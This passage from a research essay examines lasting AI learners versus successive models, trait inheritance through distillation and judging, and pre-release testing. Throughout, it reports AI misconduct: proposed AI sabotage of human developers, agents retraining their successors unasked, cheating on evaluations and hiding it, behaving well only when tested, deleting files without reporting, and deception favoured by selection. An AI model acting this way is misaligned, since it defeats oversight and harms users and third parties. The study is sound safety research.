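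The human case is also a poor model of one lasting learner. Over those 100,000 years, people died and others replaced them, while language, books and institutions persisted and grew. Humanity is therefore a mixed case by the three questions that distinguish the two routes. Byrnes's argument allows for this, since it applies equally to a group of AIs working together. If Byrnes is right, progress depends on how well learning carries over, and a succession of models could also have all three ingredients if each inherited enough from its predecessors.

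### Whether discovery needs changing weights

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes also argues that a system can't keep discovering new things unless its weights change. If so, a lasting learner would have an advantage, at least over any single frozen model. A large group of brilliant people sealed in a building for the equivalent of 100 years would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes thinks a group of frozen language models would not, however much text they could keep in view.

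A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Suppose a developer trains a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then gives it a textbook on the subject. To understand eigenvectors, the model has to understand matrices, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors themselves, all in a single pass. For the next token it starts again with the same weights, and the textbook is as unfamiliar as before. Any notes it has written are just as unfamiliar. A student would struggle with the book too, but after some weeks of study her brain would have changed and she would start to understand it.

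Critics replied that writing gets around this limit. A model with 100 layers that reasons through 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 steps in sequence, although each result has to reach the next pass through a single token. A model could explain matrices to itself in terms its early layers quickly absorb, and then go on to eigenvectors. Byrnes answered that a good textbook already contains such explanations. The critics' best response was that training might teach a model to write notes suited to its own way of reading, which no textbook author could do.

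Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote, so both sides were guessing at its result. The point about a single pass is sound, but it doesn't show what a long series of passes can achieve. Byrnes also offered indirect evidence: companies were spending billions of dollars on training data, models struggled with large and unusual private codebases, and mathematicians reported that models had not come up with useful new concepts. These observations describe the models of early 2026, and the one about mathematics is especially out of date.

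The answer also depends on how much work needs new concepts. One critic argued that AI research needs few, because statistics, machine learning and software engineering already supply most of them. Anthropic similarly argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making systems bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If this is right, frozen models could automate most AI research before anyone had built a good lasting learner.

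*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 forum essay, proposes that written notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In its example, a model has a context window of a million tokens and reserves half for the current task. It does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of lasting notes on each, so the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then the company has released a better model, which inherits the notes and shortens them. If the notes grew by only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last well over a year. The model would keep more detailed records in searchable files.

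The essay's numbers are invented, and it reports no experiment. It also concedes that current models are often poor at deciding what a later copy of themselves will need to know. But it usefully distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent. Notes can supply a company's preferences or the history of a project, whereas under this scheme greater intelligence comes only with the next model. Notes also transfer fairly easily to a new model, but a customer whose system had learned through its weights might have to repeat that training on the next one.

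Changing the weights does not guarantee new understanding either. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes the edit behind Fan and colleagues' gain of 6.6 percentage points. The model found an internal pattern that separated the answers it finished from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern. The self-diagnosis is impressive, but the edit probably just helped the model use mathematics it already knew. Learning a subject absent from the training data would be a much harder test.

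Even if Byrnes is right that discovery needs changing weights, the changes could come in the next model, trained on data that includes the old model's written findings. One of Byrnes's critics suggested that a lineage of models therefore learns as a whole, slowly and in large steps. The dispute is then largely about delay. A lasting learner would have the advantage where each discovery depends on the last and waiting months for a new model would stall the work. If larger training runs and better designs add more than experience does, as they seem to have done so far, a succession of models would do better. If the interval between models shrank to an hour, the two approaches would learn at nearly the same speed, though a company could still compare the new model with the old one before switching, as Cursor does.

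### Whether a capable AI would want to improve

Forecasts of runaway self-improvement usually assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most such AIs would have good reason to refuse. Salib accepts that words like "want" and "fear" may be metaphors, because the argument requires only that these systems act as if they had goals.

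Common fears about advanced AI rest on three premises: a highly capable system could have almost any goal, survival and resources would help it achieve that goal, and it is very hard to give a system exactly the goals its maker intends. None of these premises depends on the maker being human, so an AI that built a stronger AI would face the same risk as people do.

An AI that trains its successor on the same objective people used to train it may still produce a successor with different goals, because the goals a system learns can differ from the objective it was trained on. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, and it learned to value collecting keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips that has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective,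 but the successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips but fails to serve the first AI's goal of bending metal.

Salib applies the same reasoning to an AI that retrains itself. If retraining would turn the bending system into a casting system, it has as much reason to avoid retraining as to avoid building a rival. The argument depends on whether the system's goals survive, so it holds whether or not the retrained AI counts as the same system.

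Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of doing so, and giving a stronger system the right goals. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks recognizing the danger will probably come first and controlling goals last. Most people can follow the argument about danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved the problem of giving a stronger system the right goals. Salib therefore predicts that, if it were up to the AIs, progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability. Human developers could still push ahead, and Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate to stop them by corrupting data or planting bugs. An AI that did this would be badly misaligned, even if the delay benefited people.

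The most common reply is that many improvements carry little risk to a system's goals. An AI could use faster chips, build better tools or run temporary copies of itself and then delete them. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe, but warns that a great increase in speed might change a system's priorities and that copies could become competitors if each valued only its own output. Both are real possibilities, but they don't show that every useful improvement is too dangerous. A cautious AI could become considerably more capable before it reached the risky improvements.

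Critics also suggest that an AI could change itself in small steps and keep backups. In this respect, retraining itself differs from building a successor more than Salib acknowledges. An AI that builds a separate successor remains intact and can test the new system before giving it any power. An AI that retrains itself may lose the goals it would have used to judge the result, and the changed system might have no reason to restore the backup. The backup would protect the original goals only if something outside the system decided when to use it.

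AI systems have so far shown little of the reluctance that Salib predicts. Claude does much of the work on its successors, though under human direction. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports that, in controlled experiments, a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model behind its own future instances without being asked. These cases suggest that developers shouldn't count on an AI to be reluctant to help replace itself. They don't refute Salib, though, because the systems may not have had lasting goals to protect or may not have recognized a threat to those goals.

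Salib's argument also applies only to improvement that an AI chooses. A system that learned a little from each day's work would never have to decide whether to become something different, so its goals might change even if it strongly preferred to keep them.

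## What new models inherit from older ones

Salib's argument concerns successors that differ from their predecessors, but a developer who replaces a faulty model worries that the successor will have the same fault. A replacement gives a fresh start only if none of the fault's causes carry over, and they might do so through at least five channels.

| Channel | What carries over | Would new random weights block it? |
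|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | The older model itself, as the starting point for further training | Yes |
| The older model's outputs | Answers, code or other text used as training data | No |
| The older model as judge | Its scores, or its choices among answers | No |
| Public text | Descriptions of how earlier AI systems behaved | No |
| Reused training setup | Tasks, code and rules for giving rewards | No |

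Developers who start again from random weights therefore close only one of the five channels of inheritance. A system that is improved rather than replaced keeps everything by default. Developers who replace a model can choose what to keep, but they may reuse something without knowing that it caused a fault.

### Family trees of open models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest survey of shared weights. It covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public library where developers post models for others to use and adapt. Each model's record lists facts such as its licence, languages and task. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model can name the parent in the record, and the researchers used these links to build family trees. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Eighteen of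 them come directly from IBM's model, and only two of those have descendants of their own. Some other lines are nearly 40 generations deep.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by counting the terms in each model's metadata, giving less weight to terms that appear in most records, and calculating how closely two models' counts matched. They used only fine-tuning links, so each model had one parent. Members of the same family were much more alike than random pairs. Two other measures and a comparison of model cards, the pages that document each model, showed the same general pattern.

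Sibling models were more alike than parent and child, which random changes would not produce. If each child randomly changed a tenth of its parent's traits, it would differ from its parent in 10% of them, while two siblings would differ from each other in about 19%, because their changes are independent. Siblings are more alike only if they tend to change in the same direction. For example, a parent may support ten languages under a restrictive licence, while both of its children list only English and a permissive licence. The records contain many such drifts. The licence changed in 15% of parent-child links, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering, mostly from restrictive to permissive.

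These traits are metadata and documentation, not behaviour, so two models with the same licence and language could respond quite differently to a dangerous request. Some of the resemblance may come from the software that fills in the records, since about 30% of the derived models' cards are labelled as automatically generated. The study is good evidence that families of models are large and deep, but it can't show which behaviours models inherit.

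The trees also depend on developers to name the parent honestly. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, point out that open libraries often have no reliable way to check such claims, and propose a test. It subtracts the child's weights from the parent's and adds the result to the weights the parent's training started from, producing a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. If the child really descends from the parent, the knowledge it kept and the knowledge in the third model should together account for the parent's knowledge. The test is only for fine-tuning, so it isn't designed to detect a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs.

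### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Training a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, is called distillation. If the teacher has a fault, the obvious precaution is to delete every example in which the fault appears. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can fail, and called the effect subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

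1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about owls. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl, even though it trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues also found that students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count the letters in words wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A student trained on those answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points in a second setup.

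Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the student and teacher starting with the same weights. The teacher's weights shift slightly when it acquires its trait. Training the student to produce the teacher's outputs, even on an unrelated task, tends to move the student's weights in the same direction, so the student picks up some of the trait too.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a fragile product of low-rank adaptation, which trains small added layers. The rank of these layers limits how many independent directions of change they allow. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

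Feng and colleagues traced the first of these results to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Low ranks need larger steps, but the earlier comparison had used one rate for every rank. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights had all been trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. These figures are close to a best case for transfer, because the researchers chose the learning rate that brought out the trait most. They still show that the effect is not limited to low-rank adaptation, and they suggest that limiting how far a model can change does not necessarily limit what it inherits.

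Another finding by Nief and colleagues is better supported. Their students expressed the trait mainly when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) matched the one used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the matching prompt and in 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. A tester who used a different prompt would have missed most of the change.

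### How much a shared base matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student models had in common. For each student trained on numbers from a biased teacher, they trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives results for the small Pythia models, except for the last row, which is for a second family, OLMo.

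| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise is in how likely the student is to name the teacher's favourite animal. Transfer through numbers is therefore far stronger with a shared base, though it can happen without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a likely reason. It finds that, for two variants of one OLMo model, the internal pattern for a trait in one variant helps predict the numbers the other produces when it has that trait. The pattern did not help predict numbers across unrelated model families.

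A shared base had a much less clear advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Preferences passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs with the same base did not consistently show stronger transfer. In a related test, removing animal names from those probabilities sharply reduced the transfer, which means much of that signal was less hidden than the one in the numbers.

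Most of this work concerns small models and harmless preferences. It shows that deleting the visible signs of a trait may not stop a new model from inheriting it, but it tells us little about how easily a complicated goal would pass between frontier models.

### Inherited traits in Gemini

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant traits of Google's commercial Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than from later stages that use rewards. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three traits that distinguish Gemini from other models at that stage: expressing distress, doubting the current date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. It traces the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that produced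 the example answers. Filtering out examples with unwanted properties often worked surprisingly poorly.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, reproduced parts of this with open models. The teacher, a Gemma model, chose blackmail in almost every run of the test. The student, a Nemotron model from a different company, did so in 4.7% of runs at first and in about 26% after training on the teacher's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts. Deleting the answers that involved role-play made no difference, but having a better-behaved model rewrite them cut the rate to 8.7%.

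A third model family passed on censorship. A Qwen model denied well-documented facts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government about 44% of the time. A Llama model trained on its answers did so about 35% of the time, up from 1%, even after a filter had removed the only four examples it found about China among 20,000. When Conmy added 660 questions about China with an honest model's answers, the rate fell to about 5%. In both cases, adding good examples worked better than deleting suspicious ones, but it required knowing which fault to target.

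Blackmail did not always pass from teacher to student. None passed from Gemma to a small Qwen model, and almost none to a small Llama model, which could barely follow the scenario. Because teacher and student came from different families, shared starting weights probably don't explain the transfer. The answers may have contained cues too subtle for the filters. Whatever the cause, a developer who builds a model from scratch and trains it on answers from a competitor's model may get some of that model's faults.

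### An older model as judge

Developers also use existing models to grade a new model's work. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment can pass this way in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made a teacher model misaligned by training it on harmful answers to one narrow type of request, such as requests for medical advice. The student began as a copy of the original, well-behaved model and wrote its own answers to harmless prompts. The teacher wrote none of the text and supplied only the probability that it would have chosen each word of the student's answer. Training made the student favour words to which the teacher gave a high probability.

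The student became more misaligned than students that imitated the teacher's written answers. Changing the prompts while keeping the same teacher altered the amount of misalignment, but the teacher still determined which kinds of task it appeared in most. A well-behaved teacher could also restore good behaviour in a misaligned student.

A probability for every word conveys much more than an ordinary grade. Feng and colleagues tested a method closer to everyday judging, in which a model only selects training examples from an existing collection. Each example has a prompt p, a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. With π for the probability the model assigns to an answer, and s for an instruction to love owls, each example gets the score

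w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

The score, w, measures how far the instruction shifts the model towards the preferred answer. If that answer is twice as likely as the other without the instruction and three times as likely with it, w is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The researchers kept the examples with the highest scores and trained a student model to prefer the same answers. The student came to favour owls, although the model used to select the examples had written none of the text. Because the researchers deliberately selected for the bias, the experiment shows what a biased judge could pass on, but not how much an ordinary one does.

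### Text about AI systems

A new model can also learn from what people write about its predecessors. Research papers, news stories and fiction about misbehaving AI end up in pretraining data, and a model told that it is an AI assistant may act like the AIs in those texts.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, with the systems behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers'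 stated goals or the model's own values.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most because the synthetic documents described situations like those in the first set of questions and might have taught the model those answers. On scenarios the documents did not cover, good examples still helped a great deal, while bad examples made no difference.

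All four models then went through the same later training, which used human-style conversations and safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on extra text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. But the version trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after this later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. Stories about dangerous AI therefore do not necessarily make later models worse.

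Choosing between two written options is also a limited test of how a model would act with real tools and real consequences. The documents were about AI in general, so the experiment doesn't measure inheritance from any particular model. But inheritance through public text is the hardest kind for a single developer to avoid, because companies that share no weights or data agreements may still train on much of the same text.

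### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit is trivial, but it is the best-documented unwanted habit in successive commercial models. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for a cause.

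ChatGPT mentioned goblins mostly when users had chosen its "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had used a reward in training to encourage the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

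The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion elsewhere as they did there. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite this as a case in which training one tendency changed another. This happened within a single model, but OpenAI also describes how the habit can outlast a model. Developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and further training on those examples strengthens the habit. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

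OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause. It never offered users the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product telling the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

The habit recurred from one model to the next, and reused answers are a likely cause. But GPT-5.5 may also have learned it afresh from the same faulty reward, and OpenAI reports no experiment that distinguishes the two explanations. Parts of the training process and its data stayed in use when the model changed. Similarly, a new model with entirely new weights would probably have learned Composer's trick of deliberately issuing invalid commands if the engineers had kept the old scoring rule.

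### Why related models are weak checks on each other

When models share an ancestor, a teacher or a training setup, they may share a fault and also fail to recognize it. This weakens one of the main advantages of replacement, which is that developers can compare the old and new models side by side. A comparison reveals differences, so it may not reveal a fault that both models have. Such a fault also adds nothing to the Price equation's transmission term, which measures change between parent and offspring.

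The same problem arises when a company uses several models to check one another. Suppose three models review a program, and each misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.1% of cases. Now suppose half of each model's misses come from a blind spot that all three inherited. All three then miss the flaw in about 5% of cases, 50 times as often, even though each model's own miss rate is still 10%.

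A standard statistical formula expresses the loss as a smaller effective number of models. If n models are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging their judgements is worth as much as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth 5.3. The experiments on inheritance don't supply a value for r, because they measured whether a trait passed on and not how often related models overlook the same mistake. Developers could estimate it by planting known faults and recording which models miss them.

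Such a test covers only faults that someone has thought of. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) argues that the greatest danger is a trait that nobody has specified or tested for, since it could pass to later models through data that looks clean. A checker with a different base model, teacher and training setup reduces this risk. One that merely comes from a different company offers weaker assurance, as the spread of blackmail behaviour from Gemma to Nemotron suggests.

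## Noticing misalignment in models tested before release

Even when a new model inherits a fault, its developers have a chance to catch it, because they test the model before anyone depends on it. The argument that replacement makes misalignment easier to notice has four premises:

1. A frozen model stays as it was when testers examined it.
2. Tests reveal its faults.
3. Earlier and rival models provide a comparison.
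4. The developer can reject a bad candidate and keep the current model in service.

All four concern the model, the part the developer replaces. The tests, the people who read the results, and often the scaffold carry over from one generation to the next, so a weakness in any of them can affect every model.

### The same model in new conditions

Every copy of a frozen model has the same weights, so what testers learn about one copy applies to all of them. If a user reports a fault months after release, the developer can load those weights, recreate the conversation and look for the cause.

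But the same weights can behave differently in new conditions. Users write prompts that no tester tried, companies connect the model to new tools, and a memory that grows after release can change what the model does. Some models may also behave differently because they can tell they are being tested. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) cites 2025 research in which language models often recognised evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass, and freezing it preserves the difference between its behaviour in tests and in use.

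Rare faults are a problem even without such a gap. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of showing it, but a model that handles a million tasks a day will show it about 100 times a day. Freezing the model helps mostly after release, because all those cases come from the same model. Investigators can pool them, look for what they have in common and rerun the model to check a suspected cause. However, freezing can't extend a test to conditions that the test left out.

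### What tests find and what they miss

Tests do find faults. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The models had to find hidden text by hacking within set limits, and breaking those limits counted as cheating. Across 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%.

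CyberScoop reports that the models searched the internet for solutions, attacked unrelated systems and probed the evaluation software. When users challenged them, the models called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time. Reading the record of what a model did is therefore a better way to detect cheating than asking the model. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspect that training methods cause the behavior.

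Reading the record of a model's actions can take a long time, as Anthropic found in 2026. In October, its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had found a way around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was filtered out as spam, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

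Tests can also cause serious harm. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe an OpenAI evaluation that year with roughly 1,200 agents. The agents spent much of their effort figuring out how the grading system worked and deceiving or altering it, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, the model library. The test revealed a serious fault, but the fault harmed an outside company before any release decision.

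METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and tried to conceal something. The list is good evidence that people notice such behaviour, but it can't show how often they miss it.

### What a comparison shows

A developer may find it hard to tell whether a model's fault rate is high without seeing how other models do on the same tasks. In early December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security startup, provided this comparison for 20 models. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

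In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) defines cheating as interfering with the scoring, completing a task in a way that defeats its purpose, or exceeding set limits. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

The rates below come from Gray Swan's page and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

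| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate shows that the tasks weren't so tempting that most agents would cheat. Google's developers might have concluded otherwise if they had tested only Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between Google's two models is also large, but they differ in more than age, so it doesn't show how much Google improved between generations.

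Smaller differences in cheating rates can mislead. In the British tests, the three OpenAI models cheated in about 67, 54 and 60 of their 475 runs, too small a spread to show that one was better than another. A model could also do well on Gray Swan's measure by giving up early, because the measure counts cheating.

Comparing models also doesn't show what rate of cheating is acceptable. When every model cheats, the best one may look safe because the others are worse, and models from one lineage may share a fault that comparing them wouldn't reveal. Even a model that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat about 8,000 times in a million tasks like Gray Swan's scenarios. Low-stakes cheating may also matter beyond the tasks themselves. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to show more serious misalignment.

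Outside comparisons also tend to come late. Gray Swan tests models as companies release them, so its results can't stop a bad model from reaching its first users. Before release, a developer can compare a new model with its older models and rivals' current ones, but it has to design the tests itself and may miss the same things it missed in training.

### Rejecting a candidate

A developer that rejects a candidate loses the time and money it spent on training, but the current model keeps running, so customers lose only an improvement. The developer still faces strong pressure to accept the candidate if a rival is about to release something better. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition could weaken safety measures so much that natural selection determines which AI designs survive. Two models at the bottom of Gray Swan's table lend this some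 support, because they cheated in over half their runs and had reached the market. Their makers may have known about the cheating and accepted it, or their own tests may have missed it.

Suppose, however, that a developer rejects every candidate that fails its test. The test still affects which kinds of fault remain. If eight of ten faulty candidates have open faults and two have concealed ones, and the test catches 80% of the open faults and 20% of the concealed ones, then on average 1.6 candidates of each kind get through. The number of faulty candidates falls from 10 to 3.2, but the share with concealed faults rises from a fifth to a half.

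The developer is better off with the test than without it. If there were also 90 sound candidates and all passed, the share of faulty models would fall from 10% to 3.4%, and even the number of concealed faults would fall slightly. The problem arises if later models are built from the survivors. Suppose the test stays the same and the next generation again has ten faulty candidates, with the same mix of open and concealed faults as the previous generation's faulty survivors.

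| Generation | Open | Concealed | Rejected | Faulty survivors | Concealed share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 94% |

By the third generation, the test rejects fewer than half as many candidates as in the first, and twice as many faulty ones get through. The developer could easily mistake the drop in rejections for improvement in its models. Repeating the test might not help, because a frozen model that passed for a stable reason will probably pass again. A different kind of test would help more, and so would planting concealed faults to find out how many the test misses.

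The example partly overstates the problem, because new training runs also produce new open faults. But it also assumes that the developer only accepts or rejects candidates. A developer may instead keep training a candidate until it passes, which can make the problem worse by teaching the candidate to hide its faults. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment that penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and kept doing it.

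### When deception pays

Harris examines what happens over many generations if AIs design their own successors. The possible designs form a tree in which each program branches into the successors it might propose. The chance that program m proposes successor n is Qₙₘ, which depends only on the program. People control the program's fitness, fₘ, which is the amount of computing power they allow its descendants. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the next generation contains

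yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Because the designs form a tree, a line of descent never returns to an earlier program.

A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent. If Zₙ(s) is the total size of a lineage s generations after it started with one unit of program n, the exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows

A lineage's exponent is its average growth factor per generation in the long run. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's lineage has size 3 and B's has size 1. After three, A's is still 3 and B's is 4. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's descendants eventually make up almost the whole population. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade scores are meant to estimate something similar from test results.

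An exponent can't rise from parent to child, because any success of the child's lineage also counts as the parent's. If every program can only produce a slightly worse successor, fitness keeps falling no matter how wisely people allocate computing power.

Harris therefore adds the condition that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and only ever produces more copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that can be reached. The locked copies preserve each advance while other branches explore. A frozen model preserves a developer's progress in much the same way, provided people keep running it.

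This result is reassuring only if fitness measures what people want. Harris next supposes that it has two parts:

f = f(capability) + f(deception)

The second part of fitness is any extra computing power an AI gains by misleading its human evaluators. With locked copies and limited fitness, the population approaches the maximum of both parts. Suppose capability can add at most 10 units to fitness and deception at most 4. An honest program with perfect capability has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceptive one has 14. The deceptive line grows 1.4 times as fast per generation, so after ten generations it is about 29 times as large as the honest one.

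The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that deception benefits an AI. Harris also assumes that deceptive AIs are no better or worse than others at designing capable successors, and that neither people nor AIs change their strategies in response to what they observe. Real developers would surely change their tests after discovering a deception. The model also leaves out successors that combine parts of several earlier systems. It is still useful for showing that selecting for capability doesn't eliminate deception when a system can be both capable and deceptive.

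Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but not for fooling the measure, as agent 114 did when it removed the markers from its log. Objective measures would also be hard to apply to qualities such as honesty or good advice, which people may have to judge. Even if nearly the whole population reaches the highest fitness, one rare program could still cause a catastrophe.

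### Simulations of better and worse tests

Eicher uses simulations, with no real language models, to ask how much the quality of the test matters. Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its true value to the world and another for how good it looks on an alignment test. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. Models whose beliefs look better on the test are more likely to become parents of the next generation.

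In the simplest version, both numbers come from bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, with a correlation ρ between them. The expected starting share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This gives 25% if looks and value are unrelated, and about 10% if their correlation is 0.8. After selection, the average share fell from 34.7% at a correlation of zero to 0% at a perfect correlation. True value rose from about zero to 0.398 across the same correlations, but average test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43. A population with a useless test therefore scored about as well as one with a perfect test, so evaluators couldn't tell from the scores whether their test was any good.

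A second version drew beliefs from three clusters: beneficial ones that look good, fairly neutral ones, and harmful ones that look just as good as the beneficial ones. When the harmful cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs, meaning those that look good but do harm, made up 31.8% at the end, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. When it supplied 50%, they made up 55.3%. Comparing 10% with 31.8% overstates the increase, because the 10% counts only the harmful cluster, while the 31.8% also includes some beliefs from the neutral cluster. The models' average true value fell to about zero when the harmful cluster supplied 30% of the beliefs.

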